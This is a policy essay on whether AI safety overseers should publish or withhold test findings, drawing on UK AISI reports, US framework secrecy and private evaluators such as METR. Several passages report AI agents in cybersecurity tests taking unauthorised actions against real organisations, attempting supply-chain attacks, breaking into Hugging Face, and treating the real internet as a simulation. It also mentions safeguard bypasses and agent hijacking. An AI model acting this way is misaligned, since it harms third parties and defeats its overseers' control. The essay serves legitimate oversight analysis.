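The case for protecting candour would hold even if Congress made testing compulsory, because a law can oblige a company to hand over documents but can hardly oblige an engineer to volunteer her concerns. The best-known version of this argument comes from banking, where examiners have a legal right to inspect. In *In re Subpoena Served Upon the Comptroller of the Currency* (1992), the federal appeals court in Washington explained why the law partly shields communications between banks and examiners from disclosure in lawsuits. Supervision is informal and more or less continuous, so managers have to be forthcoming and examiners have to be frank about their concerns. The judges thought both would be less open without the privilege.

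Congress applied similar reasoning to cybersecurity in the 2015 information-sharing law that the government later cited when it withheld the AI framework. That law exempts the threat information companies share under it from release under FOIA, and mostly bars regulators from using it to punish the company that shared it. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) reports that officials have said the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse needs statutory protections, and notes that Congress had to decide by 30 September whether to renew them.

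One objection is that a developer often has more to fear from officials than from readers of published findings. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, reportedly after learning that users could get round the models' safeguards. Anthropic then withdrew both from all users, and the department did not fully lift the controls on Fable until 30 June, according to the America First Policy Institute. The government imposed the controls without publishing a test report. An engineer who remembers this may tell a government tester less, even if the tester promises confidentiality.

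Supporters could reply that the government should also promise not to punish companies for what they volunteer, as the 2015 law mostly does, while keeping the power to make them fix faults. That seems workable, but an overseer could make that promise and still publish its findings.

Testers with good technical access also depend less on what lab staff tell them. The British AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* attributes its testers' results partly to having non-public tools and details of the safeguards. Candour matters more for questions that no test can answer, such as whether managers knew about a fault before launch.

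This argument mainly supports keeping raw material confidential, including interview notes, the names of those who spoke and early drafts. An overseer can publish a conclusion without releasing any of these, though in a small team colleagues may guess who talked. The examiner's own frankness is harder to protect this way, because an examiner who expects the findings to be published may let lawyers soften the report. She could write a blunt version for the company and a milder one for the public, but public readers could not tell how much milder theirs was.

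### Findings that help attackers

In 2025, researchers combined vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a tool that carries out tasks for users, with a known hijacking technique. CyberScoop reported that they could take over another user's agent about half the time. If they had published the method before the flaws were fixed, anyone competent could have copied it.

But this danger usually shrinks once the developer repairs the flaw. Security researchers have long told the company first and published later, often after a fixed period such as 90 days. OpenAI and Anthropic both fixed flaws that government testers had found in their systems, then described them publicly. On this view, the risk from attackers justifies delaying publication, but an overseer who never publishes needs some other justification.

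Supporters of confidentiality argue that AI safeguards are often harder to repair than ordinary software. A trick that defeats one company's safeguards may also work on a rival's model, and the rival may not know about it yet. Training a model to refuse one phrasing of a dangerous request may not stop it from answering others. Developers cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

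Whether to keep a finding confidential is hardest to decide when a developer launches a model despite knowing about a serious flaw. The public has a strong interest in knowing about the flaw, but disclosing it before it is fixed could help an attacker. Someone planning a biological attack could learn which company's model to try first even from a report with no technical detail. The risk depends on how much attackers already know. Skilled attackers probably assume that every model has weaknesses and will look for them, but less skilled ones might gain a good deal from learning which models are weaker. An overseer could set a deadline for the repair and publish the finding when it passes, which would at least give the developer a reason to hurry.

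The hazard argument justifies keeping attack methods confidential for as long as they work, and findings confidential while they point to an unfixed flaw. It does not justify withholding a count of how many models failed, or a statement that a developer ignored a warning about a flaw it has since fixed.

### Misreading and foreign readers

In *Consumers Union v. Heimann* (1978), the same appeals court considered why Congress had given bank examination reports their own FOIA exemption. Besides protecting candour, Congress wanted to prevent bank runs. If depositors read that examiners have doubts about a bank, they may all withdraw their money, and the bank may fail when it would otherwise have survived.

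The bank-run argument for confidentiality applies poorly to AI. Reporting a bank's weakness can set off a run that makes the bank fail, whereas publishing a bad test result may drive away a developer's customers but doesn't make its model less safe. Investors could overreact, but the law already requires public companies to disclose plenty of bad news.

A more serious worry is that people will misunderstand published findings. In the summer of 2026, UK AISI reported 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). A reader could conclude that one model is more than eight times as dangerous as the other. To address this risk, the institute explained alongside the count that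 the actions came from a few connected behaviours, and that it had given the models internet access and switched off key safeguards. Such explanations won't prevent every misleading headline, but if findings stay confidential, people will form their views from leaks and company announcements, which can also mislead.

The risk from foreign governments is a better reason for caution. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argued that the review's real use is to give the US government a head start on what is coming, which could be valuable for cyber offence and defence, "something you'd want to keep private anyway". A detailed account of an unreleased model's skills might also tell a foreign intelligence service which company is worth stealing from. But keeping findings from the public is only part of the protection. The Congressional Research Service pointed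 out that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could itself attract malicious actors.

Much of this advantage ends when a model is released, because foreign governments can then often get hold of it and test it themselves. They can't easily reproduce tests run with the safeguards removed, so those results stay valuable for longer. In the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), Republican senator Ted Budd accepted that the government can't ignore the risk of adversaries stealing American technology, but he asked officials to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese systems.

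### The rules of the process

Supporters have a much weaker case for keeping the rules secret. Classifying the benchmark is easy to defend, because developers could train their models on it if it were public. The framework, however, is supposed to set the terms of access, confidentiality and early release to trusted partners, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and the order did not designate it as classified.

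Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reported two defences of withholding the document, national security and the fact that it is still evolving. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told her that officials may have good reasons to classify the benchmark, but added, "There is no good reason to hide how the program works." The second defence is weak, because agencies routinely publish rules and revise them later. American bank regulators, for example, publish their criteria for rating banks, which they revised in 1996, but keep each bank's rating confidential.

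Secrecy also does little to stop developers from gaming the rules, because developers can read them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios. A company that wanted to keep a model just below the threshold for review would learn more from those consultations than from anything the government might publish.

Concern that labs won't participate is a reason to publish the rules. Semafor reported in *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* that some in the industry worried firms outside the briefings would not opt in because they knew too little about the framework. In the model, a lab that can't find out the confidentiality terms has to guess the chance of publication, and a cautious lab will guess high.

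## The case for publishing findings

Few critics of the secret framework object to the testing itself. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that security review of frontier models before release is reasonable, but objects to leaving it to officials' discretion, with no published thresholds, deadlines or outcomes. Protect Democracy, the Brennan Center and others have made related arguments. Together these amount to a presumption that overseers should publish their findings, with secrecy as an exception that officials must justify.

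Critics argue that officials who decide in private can favour or punish companies without anyone noticing, and that people who bear a model's risks are entitled to know why it was released. They also argue that outsiders can correct mistakes only if they can see the findings, and that an overseer will work more carefully if it expects people to read them. The claim about entitlement would hold even if publication never improved testing, but the others are predictions about how people behave and could be wrong.

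### Favouring and punishing companies

In February 2026 the Department of Defense designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms that limited the use of its Claude models in domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge concluded that the designation was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center for Justice's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). When the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models in June, some people suspected that the earlier dispute had played a part, which allies of the administration denied.

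The denial may be true, but outsiders can't check it. The department could have published a summary of what the loophole in the models' safeguards allowed and whether rival models had the same weakness. Readers could then have judged whether officials treated Anthropic like any other company.

The Brennan Center is equally worried about favours. Some developers have made sizeable donations to Trump or to projects linked to him while lobbying for exemptions from regulation. This does not show that a donation ever changed a test result. But when decisions are made in private, some people will see an approval as cronyism and others will see a rejection as revenge, as Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* describes. Secrecy also hurts a company that passes honestly, because it cannot prove that it did.

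Secrecy about the rules can favour some companies even if officials are scrupulous. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) writes that the large labs that commented on the draft framework had a head start because open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. The disadvantage to open-source developers may be small for now, since Semafor cited a Politico report that the vetting would cover only top-tier products from American developers. It would grow if officials extended the framework to open models, as they have considered doing. A coalition from the left and the right has asked the White House to publish the framework.

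Publishing findings exposes favouritism only if readers can compare companies. A detailed report on one lab doesn't show whether another lab got an easier test, or no test at all. This is therefore a stronger reason to publish the same few facts about every model than to publish a long report about one.

### Reasons for the people who bear the risk

Suppose a tester wrongly clears a model, and criminals use it to shut down a hospital's network. The mistake harms the hospital and its patients, but the government keeps it secret. Chinen (2009), in *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions*, describes this problem in intelligence work, where secrecy lets a government shift the consequences of inaccurate information onto citizens without answering for it. He draws on the political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, who hold that people who impose their will on others owe them reasons they can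 understand.

Officials often claim to have good reasons that they cannot share. When Attorney General Alberto Gonzales defended warrantless surveillance under George W. Bush, he said it had been extremely helpful against terrorism but that he couldn't give examples because the programme was classified. Sagar uses this case in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* to show that citizens can't assess such a claim on its merits and can only decide how far they trust the person making it.

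As the Brennan Center noted, the voluntary American review also appears to let a developer release a model even if the government still has concerns when the 30 days run out. The company might face a backlash from officials, but its customers may never learn that officials objected. If the company then mentions that the government reviewed the model, customers will probably be more reassured than they should be. Officials could fix much of this by publishing one sentence per model saying whether the reviewers had unresolved objections at launch.

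Voters in large democracies delegate most decisions and don't expect to see the reasons for each one, but they still need some evidence of how well their delegates are doing. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, made a narrower demand, telling CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law on these issues. Officials could meet that demand without revealing any test result.

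### Outsiders who can raise the alarm

When an AI system fails at a bank, the bank needs to know whether it set the system up badly or the model was already faulty. Homeland Security News Wire argues that independent evaluation should help buyers tell the difference, which a secret evaluation cannot do. Senator Budd relies partly on the same benefit to businesses in his letter asking officials to let CAISI publish.

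Publishing findings would also let outside researchers check the evaluators. The June order makes the NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, jointly responsible for the classified tests. CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, which also doubts that the Treasury has the expertise to lead. These agencies may still run good tests, but nobody outside can look for errors in them.

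Developers need published findings less than buyers and researchers do. Meserole (2026), testifying for the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, said the forum runs a private channel for sharing information about capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats. So even without a government report, a lab may hear about a flaw that also affects its own model. The channel doesn't help a hospital choosing between two products, or a university researcher who wants to repeat a test.

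The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz gave the best-known account of how outsiders help to supervise an agency in "Congressional Oversight Overlooked" (1984). Critics had complained that Congress neglected its duty to oversee the agencies it had created, and McCubbins and Schwartz replied that what looked like neglect was mostly a different kind of oversight. Congress can send out "police patrols", examining a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative to look for violations. It can also set up "fire alarms", which are rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, complain and seek a remedy. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators prefer fire alarms because they spend less time on decisions that nobody minds and get credit for helping people who do complain.

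This theory helps to answer the common doubt that too few people read disclosures for them to matter. The American Interest's *The Transparency Paradox* (2015) observed that disclosure rules rest on assumptions about how citizens behave, and few people would probably read a 60-page evaluation of a language model. But a fire alarm needs only a few attentive readers. An insurer that prices cyber risk or a security researcher could find the flaw in a report and take it to a journalist or a member of Congress.

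However, alarms usually come from organised groups that already know something has harmed them, such as rival labs and large customers. The potential victims of a rare catastrophe aren't organised and would notice the harm too late. The industry would also read the reports closely and could use them to press for softer tests. An Independent Institute review of Brian Kogelmann's book *Secret Government* says that openness may inhibit capture by special interests, but that people tend to focus on its benefits and forget its drawbacks. For the gravest risks, fire alarms can supplement an inspector with deep access but can't replace one.

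### Writing for an audience

Immanuel Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it could not survive being made public. The philosopher David Luban, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drew the practical lesson that officials are more likely to write policies that could withstand publicity if they think publicity is likely. A tester who knows that specialists will read her report has a similar reason to run an extra trial and write down why she ignored an odd result.

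Officials might get part of the benefit of publishing findings by justifying them to a secret audience. *Secret Reason-Giving* (2020), in the *Yale Law Journal*, argues that giving public reasons improves decisions and deters abuse, and examines what happens when the government can't reveal its reasons. Officials who have to justify themselves in writing to cleared colleagues or judges will probably still think harder. Whether they think as hard as they would for the public depends on how critical those readers are.

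Watching an expert more closely can also make her decisions worse, as the economist Andrea Prat showed in "The Wrong Kind of Transparency" (2005). In his model, the expert wants people to think she is competent. If they see what she decides but not how it turns out, she has a reason to do what they expect a competent expert to do, regardless of her own evidence.

A hypothetical example shows how this could affect AI testing. Suppose that 70% of new models are sound and 30% have a serious fault. Half of all testers are excellent and always right, the other half are right 60% of the time, and no tester knows which kind she is. If everyone reports honestly, 39% of the testers who call a model faulty are excellent, compared with 56% of those who call it sound, because the weaker testers raise so many false alarms. A tester who finds a fault therefore looks better if she doesn't report it, even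 though there is a 63% chance that the fault is real.

The incentive reverses if people later learn whether the model was faulty. A tester who was wrong is then certainly not excellent, while one who was right has a 62.5% chance of being excellent.

| What the public learns | Her reputation if she reports the fault | Her reputation if she hides it |
|---|---|---|
| Only her verdict | 39% | 56% |
| Her verdict and, later, whether the model was faulty | 39% on average | 23% on average |

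The numbers are the public's estimate of the chance that she is excellent. They suggest that an overseer should avoid publishing verdicts without evidence, and should follow up on earlier reports to say what happened next. Following up is hard because a warning that leads the developer to fix the fault also removes the proof that the tester was right, and a dangerous model may do no harm through luck. Publishing the evidence would help, because specialists could then judge the quality of the work without waiting for an incident.

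Prat's objection also applies to confidential oversight. A tester who reports in private still has an audience in her superiors and the developer. If both want the launch to go ahead, she is under the same pressure to find the model sound, and no outside specialist will see her evidence.

The model predicts exaggeration where the public expects danger. An agency that depends on Congress for money may also learn that frightening findings attract more attention than reassuring ones. Or it may publish boilerplate, such as a statement that testers "identified areas for improvement", which no developer will contest but which is useless to readers. Both habits would be harder to sustain if the agency had to answer fixed questions, such as how many serious faults the testers found and how many were still open at launch. Whether publication makes real regulators more careful or more timid is an empirical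 question, and the record of bank and audit supervision provides some evidence.

Semafor's article pointed out that governments don't approve medicines or test car safety in secret. It also suggested that the government had little to hide, because nobody yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe. If so, publishing that a model passed could mislead people, but publishing the test method as well would show them how little a pass means.

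### When a secret is legitimate

None of these arguments shows that every finding should be public, so critics need a way to tell acceptable secrets from unacceptable ones. It isn't enough for officials to show that a secret is necessary. A post on the American Philosophical Association's Blog of the APA (2026) grants that governments sometimes need secrecy but asks whether necessity alone makes secrecy a legitimate use of democratic authority.

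Dennis Thompson's "Democratic Secrecy" (1999) addresses a dilemma. Some policies that citizens might well approve would fail if they were made public, yet citizens can't approve or reject policies they don't know about. Thompson argues that officials may keep a policy's details secret only if they have justified doing so in an open process. Police forces use unmarked cars on this basis. Drivers know about the practice and can object to it, but they don't know which cars to look out for.

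Sagar quotes a more detailed version that Thompson wrote with Gutmann. Under that version, the policy must be public even if its details are not. Citizens must know that officials are withholding details, be able to judge the policy's merits beforehand, and be able to examine the details after officials have carried out the policy. The table applies these conditions to an attack method that testers have discovered and to the White House's review framework.

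| Condition | Withheld attack method | Withheld review framework |
|---|---|---|
| The policy is public | Met if the overseer publishes its rule, for example that it withholds methods until the developer fixes the flaw | Officials have described it only in general terms |
| People know that officials are withholding something | Met if the published finding mentions the omission | Met, since the White House has said so |
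| People can debate the policy in advance | Met if the overseer consults on its rule first | Three large developers saw a draft, and the public didn't |
| People can review the details later | Met once the method no longer works | Officials have given no date |

Keeping an attack method secret can therefore pass the test, but only if the overseer has published a rule for withholding such methods and mentions each omission. An agency that publishes nothing fails the test even if it could easily defend each of its secrets.

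The government's best reply is that the framework is itself a detail. The June order is public, so people can learn from it that a classified review exists and argue about it. Thompson's test doesn't draw an exact line between a policy and its details, so this reply deserves consideration. But the order doesn't specify which capabilities trigger a review or what happens when a model does badly. De Mooy compares the review with export controls. The government published the levels of encryption strength and computing performance that brought a product under those controls but kept its assessment methods classified, and companies could still work out their obligations. By that standard, most of what the framework is supposed to contain is policy rather than detail.

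Manes (2018), in *Secret Law*, makes the same distinction with an analogy from policing. People accept that a judge may seal a particular search warrant, but they wouldn't accept secret rules about when police may search. He judges a secret rule by how much it affects the public, how far it departs from what people would expect, how much detail officials have disclosed, how long the secrecy will last and how few people know about it. The framework does badly on most of these criteria. It affects which products reach the market and when, it is new, and its secrecy has no announced end. Congress was also uninformed, according to TechRadar. One point in the framework's favour is that the government admits it exists, which it did not do for some of the surveillance programmes Manes discusses.

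These rules mainly guide officials and a few companies, all of whom can read them, but their secrecy may still matter to the public. Christopher Kutz, a legal philosopher, explains why in "Secret Law and the Value of Publicity" (2009), written after the disclosure of the Bush administration's secret legal opinions on interrogation. Those opinions set out what officials were allowed to do and imposed no duties on ordinary people, so the usual objection to secret law, that nobody can obey a law they haven't seen, doesn't explain what was wrong with them. Kutz argues that citizens also learn from law what their state claims the right to do in their name, and that without this knowledge they can neither support nor oppose it. The framework is far less grave than those opinions, but his point applies to it too if officials are in effect deciding who may use a powerful technology.

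Sagar doubts that Thompson's test can work. Only officials know what harm a disclosure would do, so citizens have to rely on the honesty of the people they want to check. Giving reasons for a secret can itself reveal something, so officials will tend to offer reasons too general to assess. His example is the American intelligence budget. Governments refused for decades to publish even the total, and William Colby, a former director of the CIA, warned that publishing it would soon lead to a debate about the details. Yet the government has published a total every year since 2007, the year Sagar's article appeared, without releasing the breakdown, so officials had overestimated the harm, or at least overstated it.

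His objection applies more to attack methods than to the framework. The public has to take an overseer's word that a method still works, although a fixed publication deadline would limit how long the overseer could keep making that claim. The developers under review have already read the framework's rules, so officials need to explain what a hostile reader would learn from them that the companies' own staff couldn't pass on.

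Sagar concludes that democracies depend in practice on leaks to expose the abuse of secrecy. He finds this unsatisfactory because it leaves oversight to the judgement of individual officials and journalists. In June, the public learned from unnamed sources, rather than from an official announcement, that CAISI had paused its reports.

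## Whether publishing findings costs overseers their access

The case for confidentiality rests on the prediction that developers will show an overseer less if it publishes its findings. UK AISI provides the best available test. It cannot compel any company to hand over a model, and in 2026 it published several unfavourable findings that named the company involved. If the prediction were right, Anthropic and OpenAI should have started withholding models. Anthropic did so for several weeks that autumn, though probably for another reason.

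### What UK AISI publishes and what it keeps back

The institute has become more open over time. When it released its first test results in May 2024, it declined to say which companies' models it had tested, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. By that November it was naming the companies, and by 2026 it was naming them in reports they probably disliked.

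In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, UK AISI promised to publish only "a select portion" of its results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive or national security information. Ministers also refuse to confirm which models it has seen. Asked in a parliamentary question in January 2026 whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute their latest models before release, Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government gives no running commentary on this, citing commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

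Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the institute leaves out, but its list of blog posts gives a rough idea. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, but the titles and summaries AISI had posted by then name only five as test subjects, one from OpenAI and four from Anthropic. Its research papers may name others. No title or summary up to October 2026 names a model from Google, xAI or Meta, although according to the parliamentary question, Google DeepMind had provided Gemini 3 before release. Perhaps those results were dull, or the companies objected. Either way, the public evidence on whether developers tolerate publication comes almost entirely from OpenAI and Anthropic.

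Developers hear the results before the public does. In its 2024 account of its methods, the AI Security Institute wrote that it needs enough time to report back to a lab before the lab launches a model. It also drafts its reports, including the kind of headline claims it expects to make, before it receives a model. This should make it harder for anyone to soften the framing once the results are in. Neither practice settles whether a developer can demand changes to the public version.

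The access agreements would presumably show whether overseers can lose access for publishing findings, but they don't appear to be public, and there is no known request for them under Britain's Freedom of Information Act. Such requests can work. UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026) reports that Valliance, a consultancy, used the Act to ask about a separate memorandum between the government and OpenAI, and learned that the technology department had run no trials under it in seven months.

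Precedent also supports disclosure. In 2006 the Information Tribunal ordered Derry City Council to release its agreement with Ryanair over the use of the city's airport. The tribunal held that the exemption for information given in confidence didn't apply, because a contract negotiated between two parties isn't information that one of them obtained from the other. The government could still invoke the exemption for commercial interests, but a clause about who may edit a report would be hard to defend as a trade secret.

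### Four publications and the access that followed

In December 2025 the institute published its first Frontier AI Trends Report, which pools two years of tests on more than 30 models. The UK government wanted the report to improve public understanding and build trust, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* cautions that the results come from controlled tests and do not assess real-world risks. Pooled results can show that models are improving quickly at some dangerous task without embarrassing any one company. Developers therefore had little reason to object, so the report is weak evidence of what they will tolerate.

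The institute's April 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview named both the model and its developer, Anthropic. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the 32-step network attack that testers later gave Kimi K3. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. The institute also reported that Mythos Preview failed to finish a second simulation, which made the model look less formidable. The post doesn't mention the terms on which Anthropic gave access.

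Access continued. A month later the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 received a similar named evaluation that spring. Microsoft, which had not been the subject of such a report, announced a new testing partnership with the institute in early May.

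But these reports may not have hurt the companies. Anthropic was already claiming that Mythos was too powerful for general release, and a government laboratory had confirmed that the model was better at hacking than any other it had tested. A high score on a hacking test can alarm the public while impressing customers and investors.

The August report, on the 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, was less flattering. The institute discovered the actions on 28 July and published its findings a week later, the same day another testing organisation disclosed similar incidents, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

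UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the number of test runs for each model, which allows a fairer comparison than the raw counts of 17 and two actions. Mythos 5 acted outside the test's limits in 9 of 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3%). The institute tested seven models, and its post doesn't name the other five. It also doesn't name the software project or the people that the agents targeted.

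The institute told GitHub, the software platform involved, before publishing. It also brought in Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the two developers and CAISI, according to a reader's summary on Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* noted that OpenAI confirmed the findings.

The report places much of the blame on the institute itself. Its staff had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, had set up some tasks incorrectly, and had not reconsidered the risks of internet access quickly enough as models improved. The institute said it would ask METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to review the incident. This candour matters for public accountability because an overseer that keeps everything confidential can hide its own mistakes. The candour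 may also have made the report easier for Anthropic and OpenAI to accept.

On 28 September the institute published a finding that was less favourable to OpenAI. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The Next Web reported rates of 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber misuse filters switched off. OpenAI had written in its safety overview that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall.

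Both claims could be true, because OpenAI described an average over many tests and the institute described one kind of behaviour. But a buyer who had read only OpenAI's overview would have got the wrong impression of that behaviour. OpenAI was more careful in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied the launch. Six days later it added a statement to the card that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. Gooding pointed out in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that outside evaluators' adverse findings appeared in the system card but not in OpenAI's launch announcement.

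OpenAI kept giving the institute models. In early December the institute published results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which had beaten its most advanced cyber test in 5 hours and 18 minutes for about $50. The institute's staff had expected the test to last for months. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, OpenAI said the staff had used a pre-release version, which lacked the public model's barriers against cyberattacks. So OpenAI had given the institute access to an unreleased model without its usual safeguards, after the institute had published an unwelcome finding about the previous one. This is the best single piece of evidence against the prediction that overseers lose access when they publish findings.

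| Publication | Developers named | Next known access |
|---|---|---|
| Trends Report, December 2025 | Results pooled | Mythos Preview, tested by April |
| Mythos Preview evaluation, April 2026 | Anthropic | Newer version of the same model, by May |
| Report on unauthorised actions, August 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | OpenAI provided GPT-6 Astra before release; Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra finding, September 2026 | OpenAI | Pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, results published in December |

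### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, four weeks after the August report, without first giving it to the institute. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites the *Financial Times* as reporting that no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic gave no public explanation. According to Kelly, by 25 September it had declined to submit a model twice in a month. The timing makes it look as though Anthropic was reacting to the August report.

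The rest of the evidence points to the American government. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the loss of access to Washington's request that developers keep new models from the British. According to The Indian Express, the institute said in a letter published in September that Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, didn't have it either. It had only just begun testing the older Mythos 5 after months of talks, so it had little chance to publish anything that might offend Anthropic. OpenAI, which the August report had also named, gave the institute GPT-6 Astra in the same few weeks.

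The Trump administration had withdrawn the request by 11 October, according to a *Telegraph* report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon among the models the institute was then testing, so it isn't certain that Anthropic has resumed sharing models before release.

The White House, which had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing in June, might also have disliked British publishing. In that case, the institute would have lost access because of a government's objection to its publishing, rather than a company's. But according to the reports, the Americans mainly wanted to test the models first, and the institute would have had the same problem if it had never published. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, wrote on LinkedIn that any British strategy that relies on the institute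 beyond the next two years "is unserious".

If the Mythos 5.1 decision had nothing to do with publication, none of the four publications in the table caused a loss of access. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. If each publication had a one in five chance of ending a developer's cooperation with the institute, there would still be about a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of no losses after four publications. That chance would fall below 5% only after 14 publications, and both figures assume that the cases are independent, which they are not.

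The four publications also leave out the kind of finding a developer would most want to suppress. None appears to accuse a company of launching a model over the testers' objections. The August report stresses that the models were tested in configurations not commercially available. A report showing that a developer knew of a serious fault in a product on sale would put far more strain on a voluntary arrangement.

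Access can also shrink in ways that nobody outside the company would notice. The institute's testers could still get models with the safeguards switched off, which is easy to check. But testers can't tell whether an engineer decided not to mention a worrying result, or whether a company stopped sending internal documents it was never obliged to send. In the earlier participation model, a lab that fears publication cuts back to narrow access long before it refuses outright. The one piece of public evidence on this points the other way. In July 2026, after the Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 reports, AISI published early lessons from testing the monitoring systems that frontier companies use internally, so companies were still granting access that goes deeper than testing a model.

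### What private evaluators can publish

Private evaluators with access to AI companies have also published their findings. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI cooperated with METR and Redwood Research, both non-profits. Each published a report in August, on the same day as OpenAI's own technical report on the incident, so the three organisations presumably coordinated the timing. METR's report focused on the agents' behaviour and reasoning. METR judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored. About 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack.

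METR remained welcome afterward. OpenAI promised it deep access under a wider agreement, and Anthropic signed its own agreement with METR within weeks. However, Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in, so OpenAI had much less to lose from an outside report. A company in that position may even need one, because few people would trust its own account.

Anthropic's agreement with METR covers four incidents in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic described the main terms in September. METR gets wide-ranging access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended by mutual agreement. Anthropic said it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary,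 but it can refuse an extension under the agreement. Its summary of the terms does not cover what METR may publish.

Preparing for an outside review had already improved Anthropic's own account. In July the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

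Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures, largely because the models' written reasoning described the real internet as a simulation. In September it concluded that this reasoning was biased towards seeing a simulation despite considerable evidence against it, and that its July claims had been too strong. Anthropic reached this view itself, before METR had reported, but the change still illustrates why a company's first account of its own incident should not be treated as final.

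METR's October 2026 report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research is a better test of what a private evaluator can publish, because no incident had made the subject public. The published version contains redactions. Byrne (2026), who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about them on 4 December. Anthropic had declined to give his committee the full text, saying the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers' work if it became public. Anthropic nonetheless broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and called the findings serious.

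METR published a serious conclusion about Anthropic while Anthropic kept the supporting details private. A government overseer would want roughly the same arrangement. But readers have to trust that the redacted passages contain only what Anthropic says they contain, and that they would not change the conclusion.

The main weakness of these arrangements is that a company can easily end them. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving evaluators permanent access to verify companies' safety measures. Permanent access would help an evaluator that publishes its findings more than seeing more of the company's files would, since an evaluator that expects to negotiate an extension in a month has a reason to soften its findings. But a company can promise permanent access and still withdraw it, and might do so if an evaluator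 published something truly damaging. So far no public case has tested such a promise.

### The European alternative

If the law obliges a developer to answer an overseer's questions, the overseer can't lose those answers by publishing its findings. The European Commission's AI Office sent its first binding requests for information in late August 2026, a few weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Under the AI Act, such a request must include its legal basis and purpose, the information required, a deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, or €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, which is more than most published reports would cost it.

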